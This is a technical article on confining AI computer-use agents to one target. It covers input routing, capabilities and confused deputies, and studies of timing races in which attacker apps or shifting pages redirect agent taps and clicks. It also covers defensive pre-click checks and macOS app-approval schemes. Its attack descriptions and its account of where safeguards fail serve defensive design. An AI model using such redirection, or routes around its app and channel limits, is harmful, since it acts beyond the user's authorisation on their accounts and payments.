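# Least-privilege action channels for AI agents: confining clicks, keystrokes and commands to one target

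## How a synthetic click reaches a program, and what least privilege requires of it

A least-privilege action channel lets an AI agent act on one thing, such as a single window or a single robot arm, and nothing else. Many agents need one because of how they operate software. A program takes a screenshot, a model reads it and outputs an action (click at this point, type this text), and another program, the harness, turns that output into mouse and keyboard events. These events are called *synthetic input* because software generates them. On an ordinary desktop, they enter the *input layer*, the path by which the operating system carries device events to whichever window has the focus or lies under the pointer. Every program in the session shares that path, so a click meant for a spreadsheet can press a button in a mail program.

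An *effect channel* is any route by which an agent's output changes something outside the model. Input events are one such channel, as are clipboard writes, shell commands and motor commands. A channel's *bound target* is the one process, window, display, browser tab or actuator that it can address. Ordinary synthetic input has no bound target. Following a click from the mouse to the program helps show what it would take to supply one.

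### From the device to the program

On Linux, the kernel reads the device and translates its signals into a standard event format, evdev. The next step depends on whether the display system is X or its newer replacement, Wayland, according to Wayland's developers. Under X, the kernel passes the event to the X server, which works out which window the event affects and sends it to the programs that have asked for such events on that window. Under Wayland, the kernel passes the event to the compositor, the program that combines all the windows into the picture on the screen. The compositor finds the right window using its scene graph, a data structure that corresponds to what the screen shows, and converts the screen coordinates into window coordinates by undoing any scaling or rotation it had applied. The receiving program then responds, for instance by ticking a check box.

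Choosing which window receives a click was one of the problems the Wayland developers saw in X. An X server lacks the information to choose correctly, because a separate compositor controls where the windows are and may have transformed them. Correct routing needs the current screen layout, but a harness that works from a screenshot has only the layout from when the screenshot was taken.

On a Mac, the window server associates each user action with a window and reports the event onward, according to Apple's *Event Objects and Types*. A mouse event goes to the window under the pointer, and a key event goes to the "key window", the one with keyboard focus, as Apple's *Handling Events in Windows* (2009) explains. Inside the application, events wait in a queue. Apple describes a main event loop that takes them out one at a time. The application object then passes each event to a window, which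 passes it to a view such as a button or a text field.

Software can insert an event at five points on this route. The earliest is below the window system. According to the *uinput module* chapter of the Linux kernel documentation, a process with write access to /dev/uinput can create a virtual keyboard or mouse, and the kernel delivers that device's events both to ordinary programs and to consumers inside the kernel. The chapter's sample code gives the virtual device a USB bus type and a vendor number.

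Session-wide injection enters a little later. Apple's *post(tap:)* call places an event in the Mac's event stream at one of three locations chosen by the caller: where device events enter the window server, where they enter the login session, or where the system has already annotated them for delivery to an application. A narrower call, *postToPid(_:)*, available since macOS 10.11, takes only a process ID and sends the event to that process.

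The remaining two points need no pointer position. Operating systems provide accessibility interfaces for screen readers and similar aids, and these expose a program's buttons and fields as named objects. A caller can invoke the Save button's press action wherever the button is. Finally, code that already runs inside the program, such as a script in a web page or a plug-in in a game, can call the function that the button would trigger.

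| Where the event enters | What the sender specifies | What selects the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual device | A key, a button or a movement | The window system, from focus and pointer position |
| Session-wide injection | A key, or a button at a screen point | The window system, from focus and pointer position |
| One process | An event and a process ID | The sender selects the process; the program selects the window and view |
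| Accessibility action | A control and an action | The sender |
| Call inside the program | A function and its arguments | The sender, within that program |

Posting an event at a later entry point leaves less routing that can go wrong, but it doesn't confine the channel to one process, because the caller can supply a different process ID on the next call. If the model's output sets the ID, the channel reaches every process to which the system lets the harness post. Trusted code can limit the channel to one process by fixing the ID before the model runs.

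### A click at (100, 50)

Take a window whose top-left corner sits at (400, 300) on the screen, in pixels counted rightward and downward. The agent has a screenshot of this window and picks the point (100, 50) inside it, where there is a Save button. A harness that uses session-wide injection adds the two pairs,

(400, 300) + (100, 50) = (500, 350),

and posts a click at screen point (500, 350). The message no longer contains anything about which window it was for.

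The sum is correct for the moment of the screenshot. The *observation-to-action gap* is the time between the screenshot and the click's delivery, during which the model has to run and the user may be working on the same screen. If the user drags the window 200 pixels to the right, its corner moves to (600, 300), the point (500, 350) is now 100 pixels outside its left edge, and the click lands on whatever is there. A smaller move can be harder to notice. If the window slides down by 40 pixels, the same screen point becomes (100, 10) in the window's coordinates, and the click hits a different control in the right program. If a dialog opens over the window without the window moving, the arithmetic is still correct, but the dialog receives the click.

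The sum is also wrong when the window is scaled. If the compositor draws the window at half size, the Save button appears at (450, 325), and a click at (500, 350) arrives at (200, 100) inside the window.

The harness can look up the window's position again just before it posts the click. This shortens the gap but doesn't close it, and it doesn't help with the dialog unless the harness also checks which window is on top. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder asked that a system check every access to every object for authority, and they were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The same caution applies to a window position that the harness read a few milliseconds ago.

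Now suppose instead that the target has its own surface, 800 pixels wide and 600 high, and that the channel accepts only points (x, y) on that surface, with 0 ≤ x < 800 and 0 ≤ y < 600. If the model outputs (900, 50), session-wide injection would add the coordinates of the window's corner and click at (1300, 350), which is in another program's window. The surface-bound channel never adds the corner, so it rejects (900, 50) as outside the surface. Moving or covering the window doesn't affect delivery, because the channel doesn't use the window's place on the screen.

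For this to hold, the coordinates have to stay relative to the window all the way to the target. A harness can accept window-relative points from the model, confirm that they lie inside the window, and then add the position of the window's corner and post the result to the session. The interface looks confined, but a click at (100, 50) passes the range check and still lands on the dialog because delivery isn't confined to the window.

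Memory protection has long worked in a similar way. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a hardware register that holds a base (the lowest memory address a program may use) and a bound (how many locations beyond it the program may use). Extra hardware checks every memory reference against that range. Only the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, may load the register, because, they observe, there would be no protection if any running program could load it. The corresponding rule for input is that the agent must not be able to choose its own target surface.

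If the window closes, a session-wide click at screen point (500, 350) still goes to whatever is now there. A surface-bound channel no longer has a destination, so it can *fail closed*, meaning it refuses the action instead of delivering it elsewhere.

### Why an unrestricted keyboard amounts to a shell

A keystroke has no coordinates and goes to whatever has focus, which can change between two letters of a word. Shortcuts are a larger problem. On Windows, the Windows key with R opens a box that runs whatever command the user types into it. On a Mac, Command and the space bar open a search field that launches programs. So an agent that can send any key can open a terminal, type a command and press Enter, which gives it the same access as the user's own account. Withholding a shell tool from an agent restricts it very little if it can still use the whole keyboard. Giving it only a mouse is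 just somewhat better, because the desktop's menus also start programs.

One remedy is to give the virtual device fewer keys. The sample keyboard in the kernel documentation enables only the space key. Leaving out the modifier keys would block most shortcuts that launch programs. But removing keys doesn't control which program receives the input, so an agent with letters and Enter could still run a command if a terminal has focus.

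A list of forbidden shortcuts is weaker still, because users and programs can define new shortcuts. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults says to base access on permission rather than exclusion. An error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of exclusions tends to allow something it shouldn't and may go unnoticed in normal use.

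### Least privilege and confinement

Saltzer and Schroeder defined *least privilege* as the principle that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Their first reason was to limit the damage from accident or error, which matters here because a click can land in the wrong window without any attacker being involved. They added that fewer privileged programs means fewer to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Their companion principle, least common mechanism, is to minimise machinery that all users share and depend on. The input layer is one example. They offered all these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

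It is hard to say which privileges an agent needs for its job. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast an Android app, whose developer can list its permissions in advance, with an agent whose only specification is a sentence from the user. Their example is a browser agent told to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges, and nobody could have listed either set before the user made the request.

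Binding an agent to one window is a coarse way to apply least privilege. If the user has logged in to GitLab in a browser window, an agent bound to that window has access to every project the user can edit. The binding greatly reduces the agent's reach by excluding the mail program and the terminal, but it satisfies least privilege only to the extent that the window's contents match the task.

Two years before Saltzer and Schroeder, Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. He imagined a customer who gives data to a service and fears that the service will leak it to the service's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing a file in the owner's directory or sending a message to another process. The service can also leak data less obviously, by encoding it in the bill it issues or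 by varying how heavily it loads the machine so that another program can read the signal from the machine's speed.

Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He judged this impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the supervisor can leak information. His second rule, transitivity, also applies to agents: if a confined program calls a program that is not trusted, the called program must be confined too. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but for agents the rule must cover effects as well. An agent whose input can reach only a terminal window is hardly confined, since the terminal can start any program. Leaks also remain possible, because an agent that can click in only one window but has an unrestricted network connection can still send out whatever it has seen there.

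### Confused deputies and capabilities

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an instructive precedent for a misdirected click. The story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the administrators gave it permission to write files in that directory. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

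Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using. He considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to give such names. It could refuse names in SYSX, but SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. His colleagues added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. When he last wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

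A harness that posts clicks to the whole session has the same problem as the compiler. The user has given it the right to post events anywhere, and it takes coordinates from a model whose output depends on whatever is on the screen, including web pages written by strangers. Like the file name, the point (500, 350) designates a target without carrying any right to it. The click goes through because the harness has authority over the whole session.

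Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to act on it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would need no file names, and it could not write to the billing file unless the user had that right and passed it on.

The opposite arrangement is *ambient authority*, which a program has because of the account or session it runs in. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper's example is the Unix call that opens a file, where the caller presents no credential and the request either succeeds or fails. It compares this to a building whose doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed in. Posting a click to the session works the same way.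 Posting to a process ID partly does too, because the ID is only a number that any program can supply.

A Unix file descriptor, the handle that a process receives for an open file or connection, is close to a capability. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin slide deck, uses it to rework Hardy's case. A launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which cannot obtain another file by guessing another number. An agent system can copy this pattern with a *broker*, a trusted component outside the agent that receives its requests and delivers the permitted ones. The broker opens a channel to one window and hands over only that channel. Miller and colleagues caution that an ordinary access list governs the sockets through which processes pass descriptors to each other, so keeping a descriptor from spreading also depends on that list.

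Two further results from their paper apply to agents. The first is that a capability system of the kind they defend can confine programs. A program can pass on a reference only to a program it can already reach, so no transfer can connect two parts of the system that had no path between them. An engineer can therefore establish confinement by examining which references exist, without predicting what any program will do. The second is that the owner of an object can revoke access to it, by giving out a reference to a forwarder and keeping the control that switches the forwarder off. A broker between the agent and the window can use this method to cut the agent off in the middle of a task, without the model's cooperation.

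These measures help little if the agent also keeps its old authority. Hardy remarked that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. An agent has a similar problem if its channel is bound to one window but its process still runs under the user's account with a shell tool.

### Three grades of limit

The weakest way to confine an agent to its target is to prompt or train the model to stay there. Christodorescu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee conditional and statistical, meaning that it holds with a probability that depends on the input and the context. They compare it to a memory-protection bit that works only most of the time. If a model refuses unauthorised access in 99% of cases, an attacker can search for the remaining 1% using only text on a web page. They doubt that anyone can build a provable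 defence on such a component.

A *policy check* is stronger. Code outside the model allows or refuses each action, regardless of what led the model to request it. An approval prompt is also a policy check, with a person making the decision. But the channel can still carry the actions that the check refuses, so anything the rules fail to cover gets through. The check also needs information about what an action does. "Left button at (500, 350)" does not show whether the click saves a file or deletes it, so Christodorescu and colleagues consider rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes brittle. They point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce.

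A channel has an *architectural guarantee* when it has no way to address anything but its target, so the limit holds whatever the model outputs. Examples are the surface that has no point (900, 50) and a process that holds one descriptor and has no right to open anything else.

The grades apply to individual channels, not to whole products. The same agent may have clicks that can reach only one window, a clipboard behind a policy check, and a shell restricted only by an instruction in its prompt not to misuse it, in which case that instruction is the real limit on what the agent can do.

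Even an architectural guarantee depends on correct code. In Saltzer and Schroeder's memory scheme, a faulty supervisor can give a program the wrong base and bound, and the hardware will then enforce the wrong range. A broker that attaches the agent's channel to the wrong window fails the same way, and the broker itself relies on the compositor and the kernel. Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible but hard to write, and he saw no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping the protection mechanism small and simple, because ordinary use does not try improper access paths and so does not reveal them, and someone has to find them by reading the code.

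### Four questions for any design

Four questions make it possible to compare systems as different as a Mac desktop and a robot arm.

1. What is bound? The answer may be a process, a window, a display or an actuator, and it may differ between the mouse, the keyboard and the clipboard.
2. Who enforces the binding? A limit inside the agent's own process is worth less than one in a broker, a compositor or a kernel that the agent cannot alter.
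3. What happens when the target is missing? The channel may fail closed, or the action may go to whatever has taken the target's place.
4. What remains reachable? This takes in the agent's other channels and, by Lampson's transitivity, everything that the target itself can do.

The session-wide click at (500, 350) isn't bound to any target, and nothing enforces a limit on where it lands. If the intended window has closed, the click goes to whatever occupies that point. The agent can also reach every program the user can open. A surface-bound channel ties the click to one surface, and the broker or compositor enforces that binding. If the window has closed, the click can be refused. What the agent can reach through the surface still depends on the program behind it. A calculator gives almost no further access, while a terminal gives access to everything the user's account can reach.

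## When an agent's action lands in the wrong application

An agent about to press Send on an Android phone may answer a call instead if the call comes in while the model is still working out where to tap. *Zero-Permission Manipulation* (Qian, Qian et al., 2026) opens with this example. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) gives another from the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and partly covers the place a reader would click to continue. An agent that chose where to click before the advertisement appeared clicks on the advertisement. In both cases, the action was right for the screenshot, but the screen had changed by the time the agent acted.

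Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The standard example is a privileged Unix program that checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it by name. Somebody can make the name refer to a different file between the two steps. The usual fix is to open the file once and do everything else through its descriptor.

Jiang and colleagues carry the idea over to agents. They write Bind(a, s) for the thing that action a refers to when the page is in state s. With s_c for the state when the agent looked and s_u for the state when the action arrived, the race does harm if

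s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

A clock ticking in the corner changes the screen but not the button the click refers to. Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft had already listed "weak interface-action binding" among the flaws of computer use agents in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025). They also observed that agents generally act on a finished plan without checking the screen again.

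### How long the gap lasts

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between an agent's observation of the screen and its next action. The tests ran Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu virtual machine, using ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Qian and colleagues timed five Android agents on three tasks each and got averages between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds. Xu's mean comes from only ten tasks and one model, but the average gap was several seconds in both studies, and a window can open in a small fraction of a second.

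With Xu's mean, and the one-second delay that Xu used in the experiments, a misdirected click runs like this:

| Time after the screenshot | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness captures the screen and sends it to the model |
| 1.0 s | Another window comes to the front |
| 6.5 s | The model's answer is ready; a pre-click check, if there is one, runs now |
| 6.5 to 6.6 s | The harness delivers the click to whatever is at that point |

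For five and a half seconds, the model is reasoning about an outdated screenshot. A faster model would shorten this delay but wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) built small tasks on a changing screen and ran them in three modes. In Paused mode, the screen waits for the agent. In Replay mode, the agent sees the changes as they happen, but an answer that was right for the first screenshot still counts. In Live mode, the action has to be right when it arrives. One task was to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels a second. The agent succeeded every time in Paused and Replay modes but never in Live mode, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

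They then held the timing fixed and varied only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. At speeds from 4 to 16 pixels a second, clicks always missed at the balloon's original position and always hit at its latest observed position. At 2 pixels a second, the original click succeeded in all 100 trials, but rerunning the model on a newer screenshot failed in all 100 because the balloon kept moving during the second run.

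The refreshed click works because the controller stores which object to click and looks up its position at the last moment. Chen and Wang had to write these updates separately for each kind of task. Refreshing the coordinates did not help in a task where a trading signal reversed, because the agent then needed a different action. The controller also cannot revise a click once it has committed it, even if something changes before the click is delivered.

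### Redirected taps on Android

Qian and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit the gap deliberately. The attacker controls an ordinary app on the same phone, with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. Android lets one app bring another to the front. If the attacker's app does this during the gap, a tap the agent meant for it goes to the other app. In their example, the agent tries to create a note but presses Purchase in a shopping app.

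They tested six open-source agents on 15 tasks, which included sending a text message, installing an app, deleting files and buying something online. Redirecting a single action worked 100% of the time on all six agents, though they give no trial count for that figure. Attacks on whole tasks succeeded less often. They worked on all 15 tasks against two agents, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun, but on only 10 against AppAgent. Across all six agents, the attack succeeded in 80 of 88 agent-task combinations, excluding two that the agents could not perform at all.

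Most of the failures came in tasks with several steps or a confirmation dialog. The agents refused a dialog asking to delete files in 59 of 60 trials when it appeared without warning, but accepted it in 34 of 60 when an earlier screen had given them a reason to expect it. In the second case, AutoGLM accepted all ten of its dialogs, and two other agents accepted three of ten each. A model's judgement therefore gives some protection at a confirmation step, but none against a tap that has already landed in the wrong application, because the model chose that tap correctly.

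The paper attributes the problem to how actions are delivered. Android passes a touch to whatever component is at its coordinates, and the agents cannot tie an action to a particular process or component. Droidrun and AppAgent do select a component from the phone's list of interface elements while planning, but they then tap its centre point, so the harness sends the tap without the component's identity.

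This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem on a phone. The attacker's app has no permission to send text messages, but the agent can operate the messaging app, so the message is sent with the agent's authority. The usual defences check for other things. Malware scanners look for harmful code, and none of the 67 engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the test app. Overlay detection looks for deceptive windows, but the shopping app is genuine and fully visible. Prompt filters look for hostile instructions, and the screen contains none.

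Restricting an agent to certain apps made matters worse in tests by Qian and colleagues. The agent treated the unexpected app as an error and took the shortest way back, which gave the attacker another chance. The restriction limited where the agent tried to go, but not where its taps landed. Forcing the agent to pause for extra reasoning also lengthens the gap between observation and action. Qian and colleagues test no countermeasure, but they call for mechanisms that keep the context intact across that gap. Their experiments don't show whether a separate virtual display would prevent the redirection.

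### What changes when the action names an element

The best evidence on binding comes from browsers. Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. In five of the 14 cases, the layout changed during the gap, such as when a subscription prompt appeared where a link had been. In the other nine, the layout stayed the same, but a price, a stock level or a one-time code changed or expired.

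Seven of the agents failed all 14. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, resisted all five layout changes. They direct their actions at an element of the page, such as a particular link, rather than a point on the screen. If the link has moved, the action still reaches it, and if the link is gone, the action usually fails without affecting anything else.

This result depends on whether the action still identifies its target when it is delivered. Reading the page's structure isn't enough. The agent Midscene receives structured information about the page but acts through screen coordinates, and it failed with the rest.

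The same three agents failed all nine of the other cases. In one, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent's click reaches the Buy button it chose, but the price on the page has risen from $500 to $700 since the agent looked.

### Checking again just before the click

Another way to deal with the gap is to look at the screen a second time. Xu tested this against three kinds of change on a Linux desktop: a new window that opens over the screen, a hidden window that comes up over the intended button, and an invisible layer inside the web page that takes the click. For the new window there were 135 trials per model, split equally between a corner banner, a dialog and a window covering the whole screen. The other two kinds had 45 trials per model. The share of clicks that went astray without any defence was as follows, with 45 trials behind each figure:

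| Change during the gap | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| New window over the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window comes up over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible layer in the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The corner banner and the dialog redirected none of Claude's clicks. Qwen clicked slightly lower than Claude, just outside the window meant to catch the clicks, so its 0% is not a sign of resistance.

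The figures for new windows are hard to interpret. Xu writes that the windows appeared one second after the screenshot, but the summary table lists them as visible when the agent looked. Xu also reports that agents often declined to click because of the dialog, which they could only do if it was in their screenshot. The hidden window and the invisible layer are cleaner tests of the race, but all of those trials used small variations of one checkout page.

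Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before delivering the action and runs three checks. First, it compares the 160-by-160-pixel patch around the click with the same patch in the original screenshot, and stops the action if their similarity score is below 0.92. Next, it stops the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably. Finally, it looks for new windows whose titles contain words such as "security" or "warning". The whole process takes less than a tenth of a second.

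With Claude as the agent, the check stopped all 180 trials that involved windows. It stopped one of the 45 changes inside the web page, which Xu attributes to a stray browser animation. The invisible layer doesn't change the pixels, so comparing screenshots can't detect it.

The rate at which the check would interrupt ordinary work is much less certain. Xu reports no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, but even if the true rate were 9.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none, since (1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05. The threshold is also strict. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, excluding the patch around the click, 0.2% is 4,096 pixels, the area of a 64-by-64 square. A small video or a rotating advertisement would probably cause a false alarm.

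Xu, the study's sole author, assumes an attacker who can already run any code in the user's session. That code runs with the user's own authority, so the attacker has little need of the agent. Qian and colleagues assume the attacker controls only an app without special permissions, and Jiang and colleagues assume only a web page that the agent visits. Xu's results are therefore more useful for showing which changes a check can detect than for estimating the danger to desktop users.

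Jiang and colleagues built a check that works inside the browser. It records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model runs, and cancels the action if there are any. They added it to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed all 14 cases, then ran each case ten times without a failure. For comparison, they tried a system prompt warning to be careful about page changes, which made no measurable difference. The check detects price changes and expired codes as well as layout shifts, but unlike Xu's, it can't detect another program's window coming to the front. It also cancels actions when the page changes are harmless.

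Neither check closes the gap, because the browser still handles the last look and the click as separate operations. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between the two. They argue that an attacker can hardly target so short an interval without knowing when the model will finish. That is plausible if the attacker is a web page, but less so if it is a program running on the same machine.

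A click can land in the wrong application by accident, without an attacker timing the change. Fifty checked clicks are exposed for a total of 50 × 0.13 = 6.5 seconds, about as long as one unchecked click in Xu's measurements. If something relevant on the screen changes at random, once a minute on average, an agent has roughly a 10% chance of a collision on each unchecked click, and about the same chance over all fifty checked clicks combined. That large improvement may be enough for an agent that reads news, but an agent that makes payments all day would still make errors regularly.

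### When the agent misreads a screen that hasn't changed

Some clicks land in the wrong place even when the screen hasn't changed. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) group these with the timing race under one definition, in which the model means to act on one element but its coordinates fall on another. They consider the most common cause to be the model misjudging where a button is. Compromised software can also alter the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen can change before the click.

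One defence runs outside the agent and checks each click by comparing the screen image around it with stored examples of permitted and forbidden controls. It also compares the model's stated reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. If either comparison detects a danger, the defence blocks the click. The full check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip.

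The researchers simulated one correct click and three misplaced ones on each of 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications. Their best combination of the two parts caught 87.4% of the misplaced clicks but also blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. In a separate set of 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as Send and Confirm, the picture didn't help, because a harmful Send looks the same as a harmless one. Using the text sorted all 20 correctly, but the text included statements as blunt as "sending stolen API keys".

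This is a policy check, which Liu and colleagues call a pragmatic guardrail that offers no proof. It recognises only what resembles its stored examples. It doesn't examine typed text, and it judges each click separately, so it allows a harmful sequence of individually harmless clicks. The definition includes the timing race, but the researchers claim to cover only misplaced clicks and, in part, altered screenshots. The check judges the screenshot that comes with the action, so if the model used that same screenshot, the check can't detect a window that opened afterwards.

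### How much a bound channel would prevent

If the harness had addressed the tap in the Android example to the note-taking app, the shopping app could not have received it, however long the model took. The same is true of the hidden window on Xu's desktop, if it belongs to another program. None of these studies tests delivery to a named window or process, so this conclusion is inferred from how such a channel works. The three browser agents are the closest experimental support. Binding an action to its target also causes no false alarms when something moves in an unrelated part of the screen. It is therefore a better remedy than checking the screen again when the problem is redirection from one application to another.

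The narrower the target a channel is bound to, the more misdirected actions it prevents. A channel bound to the browser window would still deliver the click to the advertisement that appears late on the Forbes page, because the advertisement is in the same window. Binding the channel to the link itself would avoid that. Neither kind of binding corrects a model that picks the wrong button, so a check like Liu and colleagues' can still be useful on a bound channel.

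Binding can't prevent the $700 ticket error, because the target is correct and only its meaning has changed. A second check helps only if it covers what changed. Jiang and colleagues' monitor caught the new price, while Xu's pixel comparison missed the invisible layer. Even a good monitor leaves a gap of 0.13 seconds.

To remove that remainder, Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition. The browser would test the condition and perform the action as one indivisible step. If the condition failed, it would return an error so that the agent could look again. They also suggest briefly freezing the part of the page around the target. Current browsers offer neither feature. Even with the first, a condition that covered only the button's identity and position would still let the $700 purchase through.

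## Sharing the user's Mac: app approval and delivery to one process

An agent on a person's own Mac works among programs where that person is logged in and has documents open, often while they are using the machine. Developers limit such agents in two ways, either of which can be used without the other. Anthropic and OpenAI ask the user to approve each application the agent may operate. Cua, which makes open-source software for agents that operate computers, controls where each click ends up by sending every action to a named process and window.

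### Approving one application at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is often run in a terminal, but it can also operate the Mac's screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes this feature as a research preview. It is off by default, and Claude uses it only when a direct connection to a service, a shell command or a browser extension can't do the task. To turn it on, the user grants two macOS permissions: Accessibility, which lets Claude click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording, which lets it take screenshots.

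Neither permission is limited to one application, so Claude Code adds that limit itself. A session starts with no approved applications. When Claude first needs one, Claude Code shows a prompt with the application's name, any extra permissions requested, such as clipboard access, and the number of other programs it will hide. The approval lasts until the session ends, or for 30 minutes if the session came from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone.

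Even after the user approves an app, Claude's level of control depends on the app's category. Claude can look at browsers and trading platforms but not click in them. In terminals and code editors, it can click but not type. It has full control of other approved apps. Anthropic sets these levels, and the user can't change them.

Typing in terminals is banned because an agent with unrestricted use of the keyboard can run shell commands. Claude Code already has a tool for those commands, with a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and Anthropic uses the levels to steer commands there. Clicking alone can still run code, since many code editors have a Run button. The approval prompt warns that access to a terminal or code editor is equivalent to shell access, that Finder can read or write any file, and that System Settings can change the system.

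When Claude Code takes over the screen, it hides the other visible programs until Claude finishes its turn, so a stray click can't land in a mail window, for example. The user's terminal stays visible so that the user can follow the session, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots, so the model might click on a window it can't see. The per-app rule has to stop any such click, and it can only do so if it checks which program is at that point when the click is delivered.

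Only one Claude Code session can operate the screen at a time. A session takes a lock with its first action and holds it until the session exits, even if its task has already finished. A second session gets an error naming the one that holds the lock. The lock doesn't restrict the user or other programs. The user can stop the agent by pressing Escape anywhere. Claude Code intercepts the key press so that *prompt injection* (hostile instructions in something the agent reads) can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

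OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. The mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer Use* separates the macOS permissions, which let Codex see and operate programs, from the app approvals, which determine the programs it may use. If the user chooses "Always allow" for an application, Codex won't ask about it in later tasks. This is convenient, but Christodorescu and colleagues argued that the privileges an agent needs depend on the task. An approval that made sense for formatting one document will also cover a later task in which the agent opens a document from a stranger.

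Codex is stricter than Claude Code about terminals. It can't operate terminal programs or its own window, because doing so could bypass its security policies. It also can't log in as an administrator or approve macOS security and privacy prompts.

In both products, the agent's vendor supplies the software that enforces the app list. macOS has given that software access to the whole desktop, so per-app approval is a policy check. It also doesn't distinguish between windows of the same app, and OpenAI advises users to cancel a task if Codex starts working in the wrong window.

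Approving an application also gives the agent access to everything that application can do. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, which covers the company's agent for general office work, states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail application, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view but can't stop the link from opening. Denying an application doesn't solve this either, because Claude can still affect it through an allowed one.

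Both companies also let their agents work in the background. On macOS 15 and later, Claude's desktop app does so by default, without taking over the pointer or keyboard. It generally waits if the user is typing, which suggests some of its actions could still interfere with the user's. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, Codex reads a program's controls through the accessibility interface.

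Codex can work while the Mac is locked if the user enables this. It temporarily unlocks the Mac for an active task, covers every display, and locks the Mac again if it detects local keyboard or pointer input. A person at the Mac can therefore interrupt the agent at any time, but can't see whether it clicks in the wrong place. OpenAI advises users to stay present for tasks involving accounts, payments or passwords.

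### Clicking without moving the user's pointer

A click posted to the stream that carries the physical mouse's events also moves the user's pointer. In an example from *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026), the window server receives a click at (342, 198) and moves the pointer there, as it would for a real mouse. According to Apple, the event also passes through any event taps (hooks that other programs use to monitor input) at that point in the stream.

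Posting an event to a process ID doesn't move the user's pointer. Bonacci, who works on Cua's software, found that this method is enough for keystrokes, because Mac programs generally accept whatever key events reach them. If the user switches to another program while the agent is typing a word, the remaining letters still go to the original program, though not necessarily to the right text field.

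An accessibility action also specifies which control to act on. RubyDoc.info's *AX::Element#perform*, the documentation for a Ruby library, explains that a caller can make a button run the method a press would trigger, without moving the mouse or using the keyboard. This works even if another window covers the button.

| Route | Effect on the user's screen | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
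| Shared hardware stream | The pointer jumps, and the target has to be in front | Another window is at that point |
| Event to one process | The pointer and windows stay put | The program ignores events that arrive this way |
| Accessibility action | The pointer and windows stay put | The program doesn't describe its controls to the system |

Browsers need to distinguish real clicks from software-generated ones because they let a page do certain things, such as open a new window or fill the screen, only after a genuine user action. A click from a real mouse carries details that the hardware path attaches to it. According to Bonacci, Chrome silently drops clicks on page content if they lack those details.

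Cua Driver, the program that Bonacci describes, works around this with undocumented parts of macOS. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why Chrome accepts the result. Background clicking in a browser therefore depends on behaviour that Apple and Google could change. Even the public call for posting events to a process has no description in Apple's reference.

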